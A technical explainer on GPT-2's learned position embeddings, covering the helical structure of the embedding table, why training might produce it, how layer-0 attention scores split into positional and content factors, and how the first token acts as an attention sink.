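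The earlier *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (2021) subtracts the average hidden state at each time step, then averages what remains for each input word, and treats only what neither average captures as unexplained. Applied to GPT-2, this method would remove the average effect of token identity from Song and Zhong's residual. The remainder would still combine token-position interactions, grammar and the meaning of a word in its sentence, among other things.

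Ran-Milo and colleagues measured one such interaction more directly, in the first layer's MLP. They fed the MLP a position embedding with no token and added the embedding back:

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = \mathrm{MLP}(p_i) + p_i.$$

They call the result the *effective positional encoding*. If position and token did not interact, adding $p_i$ to a real token would change the outcome by the same amount:

$$N_i = \big[(e_i + p_i) + \mathrm{MLP}(e_i + p_i)\big] - \big[e_i + \mathrm{MLP}(e_i)\big].$$

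At position 0, the median cosine between $\mathrm{EPE}_i$ and $N_i$ was above 0.99, so the position signal there hardly depends on the token. At the other positions, the median was above 0.82. A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35°, which leaves a third of the squared length of $N_i$ outside the direction that the position embedding produces on its own. By this measure, the first MLP noticeably mixes position with token identity.

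This test leaves out LayerNorm and attention. When Ran-Milo and colleagues included both, the median at position 0 fell to 0.76. They ran this fuller test only at position 0, because attention at later positions brings in other tokens. Their inputs were only 40 tokens long, so every position they tested lies in the irregular first part of the table. The extended position embeddings cover all 1,024 positions and barely change with the repeated word, which suggests that the interaction may be weaker at later positions.

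## Why training might produce a helix

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token, so the helix either helped with prediction or arose as a side effect. There are two main explanations. One is that a helix lets an attention head look back a fixed number of tokens in the same way from every position. The other is that neighbouring positions end up with similar vectors, and a table of slowly changing vectors looks like a few slow waves. The explanations are compatible and fit the evidence better together than either does alone. Neither predicts the helix's number of turns, which differs even among close copies of GPT-2.

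### One rotation for every look-back

Many patterns in text depend on how far apart two tokens are, whatever their place in the window. A head that attends to the token three positions back is as useful at position 900 as at position 40. But a head uses the same query and key matrices at every position, so those matrices have to match position 40 with 37 and position 900 with 897. This is easiest if moving three steps along the curve of position vectors is the same operation everywhere.

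On a helix, it is. Keep only the three helix directions and write

$$p(t) = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; ct),$$

where $\omega$ is the angle turned per step. The dot product of two positions is

$$p(t)\cdot p(s) = r^2(\cos\omega t\cos\omega s + \sin\omega t\sin\omega s) + c^2ts = r^2\cos\omega(t-s) + c^2ts.$$

Only the cosine term depends purely on distance, but a head can remove the other term by ignoring the third coordinate. To look back $k$ tokens, the head then rotates the circular part of the query by $-\omega k$. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

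$$r^2\cos\omega(i-k-j),$$

which is highest at $j = i-k$. The rotation depends on $k$ but not on $i$, so one pair of matrices works across the whole window. *CAPE* (2021) derives the same property for the original Transformer's sine and cosine formula, where one fixed matrix, applied $m$ times, moves any position vector $m$ places along.

GPT-2 small's helix returns to the same angle about every 512 positions, so late in the window the score at $i-k-512$ is as high as the score at $i-k$. The third coordinate can break the tie by slightly raising the scores of later positions.

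A bigger problem is the breadth of the peak. With $\omega = 2\pi/512$, the score one place away from the target is lower by only 0.0075% of the wave's height. If the height is 10, attention follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 26 tokens. The head would need an implausible height of about 38,000 to put 90% of its attention on one token. The helix therefore suits rough preferences, such as one for the last few dozen tokens. Exact look-backs probably rely on faster waves in the table's weaker directions.

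Adding faster waves takes up more of the table's directions. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if positions form a ring and a score depends only on the distance between them, each wave in that score generally requires two coordinates of the table, for its sine and cosine. The paper's construction rotates each pair, as the head above does. GPT-2's window is not a ring, so the exact count may not apply, but three strong directions can hold only one wave and a straight line.

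### Why not a straight line?

A straight line also maps onto itself under a shift. If $p(t) = m + ctu$, moving $k$ steps always adds $cku$. So the need for a uniform shift does not by itself favour a helix.

But a line is much less useful in a dot product. For a given query, the score at position $j$ is $\alpha + \beta j$, whatever the head's matrices are. This is highest at one end of the allowed range, so the head can attend most to the newest token or the oldest, but not the third-last. A preference for recent tokens is still useful, and the ALiBi method builds one in by subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to distance.

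LayerNorm also makes a long line impractical. It rescales all vectors to a similar length, so on a line through the origin, all positions on the same side would become nearly the same vector. If the line does not pass through the origin, LayerNorm bends it into an arc of less than half a circle, with steps that shrink towards the ends. For example, if the line extends as far to each side as its distance from the origin, a step at the end turns through half the angle of a step in the middle. Because the steps are uneven, no single rotation moves every position back by $k$ places.

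In GPT-2, LayerNorm rescales a vector that includes the token embedding. If the position vectors are short compared with the token embedding, they change the total length very little, and the line stays nearly straight. But short vectors leave little room to keep 1,024 positions apart. If all the positions must lie within a distance $r$ of some centre, neighbours along a straight line can be at most about $0.002r$ apart. One turn of a circle with radius $r$ allows $0.006r$, and two turns allow $0.012r$. Two turns of a flat circle would put positions 0 and 512 at the same point, so the curve also has to drift in a third direction, which makes it a helix.

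This argument does not explain why the curve has only two turns. Ten turns would separate neighbours better and sharpen attention to every earlier position, although successive turns would lie closer together. The argument also assumes that something limits the length of the vectors, but Gibson's calculation only gives a reason for the lengths to be equal.

According to a Jane Street blog post, if a position encoding inside attention is linear and continuous and depends only on distance, shifting by $a$ and then by $b$ must equal shifting by $a+b$. This leaves only rotations, exponential growth or decay, growth in powers of the distance, and combinations of these. The same algebra applies to a curve of position vectors that maps onto itself under a linear shift, if we add a constant coordinate to allow for movement along a line. Exponential growth or decay over 1,024 positions would make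 some vectors enormous or others indistinguishable, unless it were very slow. The helix combines the simplest forms of the other two, a rotation and a straight line.

### Smooth similarities and slow waves

Song and Zhong started from the similarities between positions instead of from what heads need. Let $G$ be the $T \times T$ matrix of cosine similarities between the positional means. They call $G$ smooth if its entries change gradually from one row or column to the next. To measure this without edge effects, they reflect $G$ across its borders to get a larger matrix $\tilde G$, and compute

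$$[\Delta \tilde G]_{t,t'} = T^2\big(\tilde G_{t,t'} - \tilde G_{t-1,t'} - \tilde G_{t,t'-1} + \tilde G_{t-1,t'-1}\big).$$

Repeating this operation $m$ times gives $\Delta^m \tilde G$. Let the columns of $F_k$ be the $k$ slowest cosine waves across the window. The theorem is that, for any $k$ up to $T$ and any $m$, some $k \times k$ matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\big\|G - F_kB(F_kB)^\top\big\|_{\mathrm{op}} \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\max\big|\Delta^m\tilde G\big|.$$

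The left side is the largest singular value of the error when $G$ is approximated with only those $k$ waves. If the repeated differences stay small, the error shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. A smooth similarity matrix is therefore close to a low-rank matrix made only of low-frequency waves. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies account for 95.4% of the squared size of the unnormalised similarity matrix, and the ten lowest for 99.7%.

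The bound is loose. For a perfect circle traced once, the largest entry of $\Delta\tilde G$ is about $(2\pi)^2 \approx 39$, so with $m=1$ the bound is about $30/k$. Using no waves gives an error of only 0.5, so the bound is useful only when $k$ exceeds about 60, even though a circle lies in a plane.

The theorem also does not explain why the matrix is smooth. Song and Zhong call the reason unclear, but suggest that smoothness reflects the nature of language data. One plausible mechanism is that training windows often begin mid-document, so the text around position 300 is statistically much like the text around position 301. The rows for these two positions would then receive similar updates.

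Smoothness might also be useful in itself. If a head's positional score is highest at the current token, smoothness gives the tokens just before it nearly the same score, so the head attends locally. Song and Zhong found such a peak at more than 80% of positions in over 43% of GPT-2's heads. Their finding does not show whether smoothness led to local attention or local attention led to smoothness.

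Smoothness and shift symmetry together can produce a helix. Shift symmetry means that the similarity between two positions depends only on the distance between them. If the positions also form a ring, the main directions of the similarity matrix are sine and cosine waves, and smoothness favours the low-frequency ones. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a smooth curve can move quickly through the first half of the table and slowly through the second.

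### Other models' tables

TransformerLens includes nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers retrained on OpenWebText. Eight of the nine position-embedding tables form a clear helix, while that of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest model, is only slightly helical. Stanford's helices are shakier than OpenAI's and have more turns, and three directions capture less of their variance. They also lack the marked irregularity in the first hundred positions. So the helix is a fairly reliable outcome of training this architecture on web text, but its number of turns seems to depend on details of the training.

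*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows a helix in a model with no MLPs. In such a model, only the attention heads and a direct path to the output use the position table. This favours an explanation based on what attention requires, and it rules out any explanation that requires neurons or many layers.

Other model families are less consistent. Luo and Love looked for oscillations in the cosine similarities of several learned tables:

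- **GPT-2:** All four of OpenAI's sizes oscillate strongly, including XL, so its waves may lie partly outside the three directions of a PCA plot.
- **OPT (general text):** The 350-million-parameter model resembles GPT-2. The 125-million model and the three larger ones, from 1.3 to 6.7 billion, do not.
- **Galactica (academic papers):** The 125-million and 1.3-billion models oscillate, while the similarities in the 6.7-billion model come closer to a simple decline with distance.
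- **CodeParrot (Python code, GPT-2's architecture):** The 110-million model oscillates in a different pattern from GPT-2, and the 1.5-billion model differs from both.

The peaks fall at different distances in different models. Luo and Love take this as evidence that the waves don't reflect hierarchical structure in text, since the same structure should produce peaks at the same distances. They leave open whether the waves are useful, perhaps for telling distant positions apart, or are an artifact of training.

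A decline without oscillations is compatible with both explanations. If a curve makes only half a turn over the window, the similarity between positions falls with distance. Similarity can also fall when a table contains many waves, because their oscillations partly cancel at long distances, as in the original Transformer's formula. Larger models have more dimensions and might use more waves. An average over distances can't distinguish half a turn from a mixture of waves.

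Luo and Love also examined copies of GPT-2 small retrained on neuroscience articles with the tokens in forward, backward or permuted order. In all three, similarity declines weakly up to a distance of about 450, dips below zero and then returns to zero. The architecture therefore does not guarantee GPT-2's strong oscillations. The result for the permuted copy is some evidence against the idea that smoothness comes from local patterns in language, because permuting the tokens should disrupt those patterns. The strength of this evidence depends on how much local order the permutation left intact.

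BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, has faster waves than GPT-2. On computer code from GitHub, the ten lowest frequencies explained 70.2% of BERT's similarity matrix, compared with 99.5% of GPT-2's. Song and Zhong suspect that the different training objective caused this. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023) found in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* that heads in models trained like BERT attend to nearby tokens at particular distances by shifting the phase of waves from the position table. This is good evidence that heads can learn to use the rotation derived above, but it does not show that GPT-2's slow helix arose for that purpose.

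### Training small models on other tasks

If language data makes the table smooth, data with a different structure should not. Song and Zhong trained a small four-layer GPT-style model to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits, written as strings of the form "a + b = c" with one character per token. The similarity matrix of the positional means had many abrupt breaks. Its ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of it, even though they were nearly a third of those available in the 33-character window.

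Both explanations predict something like this. The distance from a digit of the answer to the digits it depends on varies with the length of the numbers, so looking back a fixed number of positions doesn't always work. Neighbouring positions also play different roles. But the "+" and "=" signs can appear only in certain ranges, and positional means reflect such regularities, so some of the breaks probably come from the text's format. A version with rotary embeddings, which has no position table, also had a non-smooth matrix.

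The addition model got more than 99% of problems right at the lengths it had trained on, but only 32.6% with one-digit numbers and between 8% and 11.1% with two to four digits. Song and Zhong believe the lack of smoothness is an "intrinsic bottleneck" for arithmetic. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model wasn't trained on short numbers and could have failed on them for other reasons. A better test would make the table smooth and change nothing else.

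The random values in the table before training also matter. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, trained small models on a puzzle similar to Sudoku. Each puzzle was a 4 × 4 grid in which no symbol could appear twice in a row or column. The model received the grid as a line of 16 tokens, so it had to work out which positions shared a row or column. Ito and colleagues varied only $\sigma$, which sets the spread of the table's initial values:

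| Position encoding | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Learned, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 96% |
| Learned, $\sigma = 1$ | 89% |
| Learned, $\sigma = 2$ | 38% |
| Fixed waves for rows and columns | 98% |
| Fixed waves along the line of 16 tokens | 78% |

All of these models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly. After training, the tables that started small were much closer to the fixed row-and-column waves, allowing for rotation, and the closer a model's table was to those waves, the higher its accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.98). Ito and colleagues explain the difference with a theory from simpler networks, in which large initial weights let a network memorise its training data without changing its representations much, while small ones force it to learn structure.

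GPT-2's table also started with small values, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This may help explain why a regular shape emerged, although the numbers are not directly comparable between such different models. The theory does not explain why that shape is a helix. In another of their experiments, the positions stood for 360 regions of the human brain, and the model had to predict hidden activity in some regions from the others. Regions that work together were scattered through the input order, yet the tables that started with small values placed them close together. So training makes neighbouring rows similar when neighbouring positions play similar roles in the data, not simply because the positions are adjacent.

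Kazemian and colleagues tested whether heads can use a learned table to find related tokens that are scattered through the input. They trained two-layer models on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a local rule. In the simplest case, a row of 16 cells evolves over time, and each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. With a separator after each row, the cells a head needs are usually 15 to 18 tokens back. But the row wraps around, so at the left edge one of those cells is only 2 tokens back. They proved that no single preference based only on distance in the sequence can pick out the right cells everywhere. The model has to use the grid's layout, which its position table does not contain at the start.

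The trained models predicted deterministic rules they had never seen with almost perfect accuracy. Their first-layer heads put much of their attention on the required cells. Blocking attention to those cells reduced accuracy, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. These results support the premise of the look-back explanation, that training can fit a position table to the offsets heads need. They are not direct evidence for the helix, because the tests measured where heads attend, not whether the table's rows lie on circles.

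## Splitting attention scores into position and content

A head may attend to the previous token because of where that token is, which token it is, or both. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, these two influences can be separated almost cleanly, because a head's attention is close to the product of a position factor and a content factor. The position factor takes only a few simple forms. In some heads it favours the last few tokens, in some it favours a longer stretch of recent text, and in others it barely changes with distance. The same split is also useful in later layers, but it is less reliable there.

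### The positional kernel

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, wrote each key as a sum, $k_j = c_j + r_j$, where $c_j$ depends on the token at position $j$ and $r_j$ depends on the position itself. The attention score from position $i$ then has two parts as well (the 8 is $\sqrt{64}$):

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot r_j}{8} + \frac{q_i \cdot c_j}{8}.$$

The softmax takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

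$$\exp(s_{ij}) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot r_j}{8}\right) f_{ij}, \qquad f_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot c_j}{8}\right).$$

The first factor comes from position and $f_{ij}$ from content. Dividing the position factors by their sum gives the *positional kernel* $\pi_{ij}$, and the attention weights follow from it:

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot r_j/8)}{\sum_{k=0}^{i}\exp(q_i \cdot r_k/8)}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\,f_{ij}}{\sum_{k=0}^{i}\pi_{ik}\,f_{ik}}.$$

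The division does not change the attention weights, because it divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number. It also removes an ambiguity in how the keys are split into $r_j$ and $c_j$. Adding the same vector to every $r_j$ and subtracting it from every $c_j$ would leave the keys unchanged but multiply all the position factors by the same number. The division cancels that number, so the kernel stays the same. If every token had the same content, the content factors would cancel too, and the head's attention weights would equal its kernel.

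In this invented example, the last of three tokens is the current one. The head favours the word at position 0, which has a content factor of 4.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position factor | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kernel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Content factor | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel × content | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Attention weight | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The favoured word gets 57% of the attention. If it stood at position 2 instead, with the same content factor, it would get 80%.

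The *effective token count* measures how widely a kernel spreads:

$$N_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \pi_{ij}^2}.$$

For the kernel above, the count is $1/(0.25^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.5^2) \approx 2.67$. A kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens has a count of $m$, so one concentrated on a single token has a count of 1. The count does not depend on where the kernel peaks, so a head that always attended 300 places back would also have a count of 1.

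### Allowing for LayerNorm

Even in layer 0, the keys are not exact sums of a token part and a position part, because LayerNorm divides $e_j + p_j$ by a length that depends on both. Gibson's solution is to treat every token as if it stood at the current position $i$, and then add a correction for its actual position. If $W_K$ is the head's key matrix, with the linear steps of LayerNorm folded into it, then

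$$k_j \approx \underbrace{\sqrt{768}\,\frac{(e_j + p_i)W_K}{|e_j + p_i|}}_{\text{content part } c_j} + \underbrace{\sqrt{768}\,\frac{(p_j - p_i)W_K}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + C^2}}}_{\text{position part } r_j}.$$

$C$ is a typical length for a token embedding. For a given current position, the first term depends only on which token is at $j$, and the second depends only on $j$.

The second denominator is the cruder of the two because it uses one typical length for every token, while the length of $e_j + p_j$ varies by about 20% in either direction. The numerator $p_j - p_i$ is zero at the current token and small near it, so the error is small there too. Most heads in layer 0 put the majority of their attention on the last 50 tokens, where the approximation is most accurate.

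Gibson tested the approximation on 100 texts from OpenWebText by comparing its attention with the real attention. Typically, about 5% of the attention went to different positions. The test covered six heads with broad kernels, so it does not show how well the approximation works for sharply local heads, although it should work well at short distances. The approximation is probably less accurate at position 0, because the first term assumes that the lengths of position vectors change slowly, and the vector at position 0 is much longer than its neighbours.

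### A map of the heads

In layer 0, a head's kernel keeps roughly the same shape as the current position moves along the text, and it depends only weakly on the current token. A single kernel can therefore describe a head fairly well. The 12 heads fall into three groups:

| Kernel | Heads |
|---|---|
| Sharply local, covering about the last 5 tokens | L0H3, L0H4, L0H7 |
| Slowly decaying | L0H0, L0H1, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9, L0H10 |
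| Nearly uniform | L0H5, L0H11 |

The later layers use the same three types in different proportions, based on the effective token counts of all 144 heads at position 512. Layer 1 has mostly broad kernels, and several of its heads attend almost entirely by position. Layers 2 to 4, especially 2 and 3, have many sharply local kernels.

Two other studies support this picture of the early layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists ten heads that attend mainly to the previous token, and eight of them are in layers 2 to 4. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) broke the output of the attention layers into separate features and found that those in layers 0 to 3 mostly represent single tokens and two-token phrases, which a head can detect by attending only to nearby tokens.

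The kernels also differ between heads that seem to do the same job. Researchers have classified L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 as *duplicate-token heads*, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. L0H1 and L0H10 have slowly decaying kernels, so they attend more to recent copies, while L0H5 gives nearly equal weight to copies anywhere in the text. L0H1 and L0H10 are also more active than L0H5 when GPT-2 small predicts which of two people in a sentence received something. The names in such sentences are close together, so attending more to recent copies would help. L0H5 may instead detect repetitions across long stretches of text. L0H10's classification is less certain than the other two, since *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does not include it among the duplicate-token heads.

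An older measure would have missed this difference. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) measured how much each GPT-2 head's attention varies between texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpreted low variability as a sign that a head attends by position. The attention of every duplicate-token head varies with the text, because the repeated tokens are in different places each time, so high variability does not show whether a head also prefers nearby tokens.

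*Induction heads* find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it. Three of them, L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5, stand out on the map for their nearly uniform kernels, which make sense because the earlier copy could be anywhere. Song and Zhong also concluded that induction heads match tokens and do not rely on memorised distances. They split the heads' scores using their positional means and found that the part comparing content with content produced the pattern.

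Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, found something similar in four models with rotary embeddings. Bento used the weights to calculate how strongly the rotations can affect each head's scores. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads that position can affect least. The calculation depends on the rotations, so it can't be applied to GPT-2, but the similar result suggests that GPT-2's position table is not what makes its induction heads insensitive to distance.

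### Six heads that summarise the text

Six heads in layer 0 (L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9 and L0H10) have broad kernels and fairly weak content preferences, so each one outputs something close to a weighted average over many tokens. Together they give the MLP a rough summary of the recent text, though heads with broad kernels can't pick out a particular earlier token by position.

The obstacle to a simple formula is the softmax denominator, $\sum_k \pi_{ik} f_{ik}$, because it depends on every earlier token at once. It is itself a weighted average of content factors, however, and averages over many tokens are fairly stable. If the tokens were independent random draws, then

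$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k \pi_{ik} f_{ik}\Big) \le \mathrm{Var}(f)\sum_k \pi_{ik}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N_i}.$$

If words were independent, the denominator would vary only about a seventh as much as a single content factor at an effective token count of 50. Real words are not independent, but Gibson found that these heads' denominators stay moderately stable within a text and usually differ little between texts.

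Gibson therefore took the denominators from a single sample text and treated them as constants. The six kernels are similar enough to replace with one shared kernel $\pi_j$. With the current token set to "the" at position 512, the six heads' combined input to a neuron in the first MLP becomes

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, w(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $w$ assigns a fixed number to each token in the vocabulary. Each word adds a fixed amount of evidence, and recent words count for more. Otherwise, the order of the words does not matter.

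In effect, neuron 704 in layer 0 uses such a sum to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "colour" and "London" raise its input, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. Gibson found it by looking for neurons with large values of $w$, although it had not been active on the sample text.

On 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, the formula's predictions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual input to such neurons, and left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It did worse on texts such as the Bible and computer code, which have an unusual share of very common words, because some of the heads attend more or less to those words than to others. All these tests used "the" as the current token, so the accuracy could differ for other tokens.

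### How large are the separate terms?

The kernel treats all of a head's positional preferences as one factor, but several parts of the score contribute to it. With the query bias included, a layer 0 score has six terms. Gibson's split groups them by whether the key's side of the term contains a token or a position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* measures how much each one matters by removing it from the scores, recomputing the attention weights $a'_{ij}$, and calculating how far they differ from the original ones:

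$$\sum_{j=0}^{i} a'_{ij}\log\frac{a'_{ij}}{a_{ij}}.$$

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the removal changes nothing.

| Term | Factor it belongs to | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Current token with earlier token, $e_i M e_j^\top$ | Content | Large |
| Query bias with earlier token | Content | Large |
| Current position with earlier token, $p_i M e_j^\top$ | Content | Smaller |
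| Current position with earlier position, $p_i M p_j^\top$ | Position | Large |
| Query bias with earlier position | Position | Large |
| Current token with earlier position, $e_i M p_j^\top$ | Position | Smaller |

The two mixed terms, which combine a token with a position, matter less than the other four. This helps explain why the kernels depend so weakly on the current token. Of the three terms in the position factor, only $e_i M p_j^\top$ involves the current token, and it is one of these two weaker terms. The effects in the table are not shares of a total, because two terms that partly cancel can each have a large effect when removed alone.

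The two large positional terms have different shapes. In L0H1 and L0H7, the query-bias term rises steadily with position, except for irregularities at both ends of the table. The position-with-position term oscillates, but it is also high near the current token. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, most of the attention went to nearby tokens, and the oscillations almost disappeared.

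A steady rise would also explain why the kernels keep the same shape. If the score increases by $\beta$ at each position, a token $d$ places back gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta d}$, regardless of the current token's position. GPT-2 small can learn this preference because its queries have a bias term, which many recent models lack.

For L0H7, these two terms alone predict attention quite well. At position 500, the head's average attention over OpenWebText texts closely resembled the prediction. The prediction failed for L0H1 because the token-with-token term dominates. Before division by 8, that term ranges from −47 to 127 in this head, while the position-with-position term ranges only from about −40 to 0. The token-with-token term is highest when the two tokens are identical, as expected of a duplicate-token head.

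Content still matters in L0H7. When the current token is "iens", the token-with-token term in this head is highest for "sap" of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Because of the local kernel, "iens" attends to "sap" when it comes just before, as in "sapiens", but attends to it much less when it appears a hundred tokens earlier. The query-bias term in this head also tends to be higher for rare tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, compared with −0.31 in L0H1.

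### A position block and a diagonal

The separation between position and content is also visible in the weights of later heads. Song and Zhong proposed that the query-key matrix $M$ of most heads has roughly the form

$$M \approx V L V^\top + D + \text{noise}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the leading directions of the positional means, $L$ is a small matrix that combines them, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix. The part with $V$ and $L$ handles position, while the part with $D$ mainly compares content. If all the entries of $D$ were equal to $\delta$, two content vectors $c$ and $c'$ would get a score of $\delta\,c\cdot c'$, which is highest when they point the same way.

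To test this, Song and Zhong removed the diagonal from $M$, rotated the rest so that the leading position directions came first, and set small entries to zero. In many of the heads they examined in layer 6, the remaining large entries were concentrated in a corner of about 20 × 20. That corner is less than 0.1% of the matrix, so this concentration is good evidence for a separate position part.

The evidence for the diagonal is weaker. A head's queries and keys have 64 numbers each, so $M$ has rank at most 64, whereas a diagonal matrix with no zeros has rank 768. The "noise" must therefore cancel much of the diagonal. A random projection onto 64 of 768 directions looks the same. Its diagonal entries are about eight times as large as a typical entry elsewhere, yet they make up only about 8% of the matrix's squared size. Much of what a head does with content could likewise be spread thinly over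 the entries that Song and Zhong set to zero. A diagonal also can't explain why "iens" attends to "sap", because the two tokens have different embeddings.

The position part of the score usually peaks at the current token in over 43% of GPT-2's heads, and such heads are especially common in the early layers. When Song and Zhong tested for this peak, they added the global mean to each positional mean because this made the peak more common. Much like the query bias in layer 0, the global mean adds a preference for certain positions that is the same for every query.

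Song and Zhong's frequency analysis gives a rough idea of how much of the full score matrix comes from slow changes with position. The ten lowest frequencies account for 91.2% of the matrix's squared size, but 84.0% comes from the lowest one, which is a constant. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so it has no effect on attention. The other nine frequencies, which are slow waves, account for 7.2 of the remaining 16 percentage points, or a little under half.

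The weights alone can still be a poor guide to what a head does. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) divides the query-key matrix of each GPT-2 head into a symmetric part, which gives two vectors the same score whichever is the query, and a directional part, whose score depends on which is the query. None of the paper's single-number summaries of the weights predicted which heads need the directional part, with all correlations about 0.1 or less.

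### Kernels after layer 0

In later layers, the keys can't be split with the position table alone, so researchers must estimate the position part. One way is to average a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. If the average content is the same at every position, the average key equals $r_j$ plus a constant vector, which doesn't affect the softmax. The map above uses this method for the layers after the first. It also leaves out roughly the first five positions, because many later heads attend heavily to the start of the text when they have little else to attend to.

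The resulting kernels are only heuristics, because position and content have mixed by then, and an average can't capture the interactions between them. Suppose a head's keys flagged question marks only in the second half of the window. The averaged keys would slightly raise the scores of every token in that half, even though only the question marks caused the increase. Later layers can also track quantities such as the number of sentences so far, which depend on both the words and their order and so belong to neither part.

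The mixed terms are also harder to assess in later layers. Song and Zhong point out that these terms would be zero if position and content lay in perpendicular directions and all entries of $D$ were equal, but the real model meets these conditions only approximately. They also proved that, when position and content vectors are nearly perpendicular, a single query-key matrix can hold four almost independent matrices, one for each combination of position and content. The mixed terms can therefore be large or small. Song and Zhong plotted all four terms for a few heads, including L4H11, where the position-with-position term accounts for the attention to neighbouring tokens. They did not report how large the mixed terms are across the model, so the only systematic evidence that these terms are small comes from layer 0.

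## The first token as attention sink and source of position

Many heads in GPT-2 small attend heavily to the first token, whichever word it is. In layers 3 to 10, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text give it 56% of their attention on average. This attention sink probably lets a head add very little to the residual stream when it has nothing useful to add. Attention to the first token can also vary with the current token's position, and at least some later heads use this variation.

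### Why heads need somewhere to put unused attention

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. An induction head, for example, is useful only when the current token has appeared before. If it attended evenly to the whole text at a new token, it would add an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream.

A token with a very small value solves this problem. Let $a_i$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to the first token, $v_0$ the first token's value, and $\bar v_i$ the weighted average of the other values. The head's output is

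$$\mathrm{out}_i = a_i v_0 + (1 - a_i)\,\bar v_i.$$

If $v_0$ is close to zero, raising $a_i$ shrinks the output and leaves the other tokens' relative shares unchanged.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found small values of this kind in Stanford's retrained GPT-2 medium. They compared the vectors a head would write if it gave all its attention to a single token. In the median head, the vectors for other tokens were on average 19.4 times as long as the vector for the first token. If such a head gives the first token 90% of its attention, the length of its output is at most about 15% of that average.

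This is a plausible reason for sinks to exist, but a small value does not prove that training created the sink for this purpose. Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 small produces its sink but leave its purpose open.

### How GPT-2 small produces the sink

The sink depends on the query bias, the first MLP's transformation of the first position vector, and the key weights that connect the two. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied all three on 100 English sentences, 100 mathematics problems and 100 pieces of computer code, each cut to 40 tokens.

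Write $b_Q$ for a head's query bias, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for its query and key matrices, and $x_i$ for the vector it receives at position $i$. Leaving out the factor of 1/8 and the terms that add the same amount to every score, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K) + b_Q\cdot(x_j W_K).$$

The second term, from the query bias, is the same for every token that attends to position $j$. In layers 3 to 10, it is much larger at position 0 than elsewhere. Heads therefore attend to the first token unless another token matches the query well enough to outweigh this term.

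Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 4 and each of 29 other tokens a score of 0. The softmax gives the first token 65% of the attention. If one of the other tokens matches the query and scores 8 instead, it gets 97% of the attention, and the sink has almost no effect.

The term is large at position 0 because of the *effective positional encoding* described earlier, $\mathrm{MLP}(p_0) + p_0$. Most of this vector's 768 coordinates are near zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation covers all 768 coordinates, these three must account for at least 88% of the variance. LayerNorm then shrinks everything else at position 0, including the part that identifies the token. This would explain why the sink hardly depends on which token comes first.

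The key weights turn these large coordinates into a high score. The second term equals $x_j\cdot(b_Q W_K^\top)$, a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x_j$. In layers 3 to 10, the weights in this sum tend to be much larger at the three outlying coordinates than at the others. Their signs also raise the score, since the key that $W_K$ makes from position 0's effective encoding points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys from other positions' encodings tend to point away from it.

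This alignment comes from the weights alone. To test whether it causes the sink, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average attention to position 0 from tokens in the second half of each text:

| Change to the model | Attention to position 0 | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
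| Swap the effective encodings of positions 0 and 1 after the first MLP | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the original position vectors' directions there instead | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
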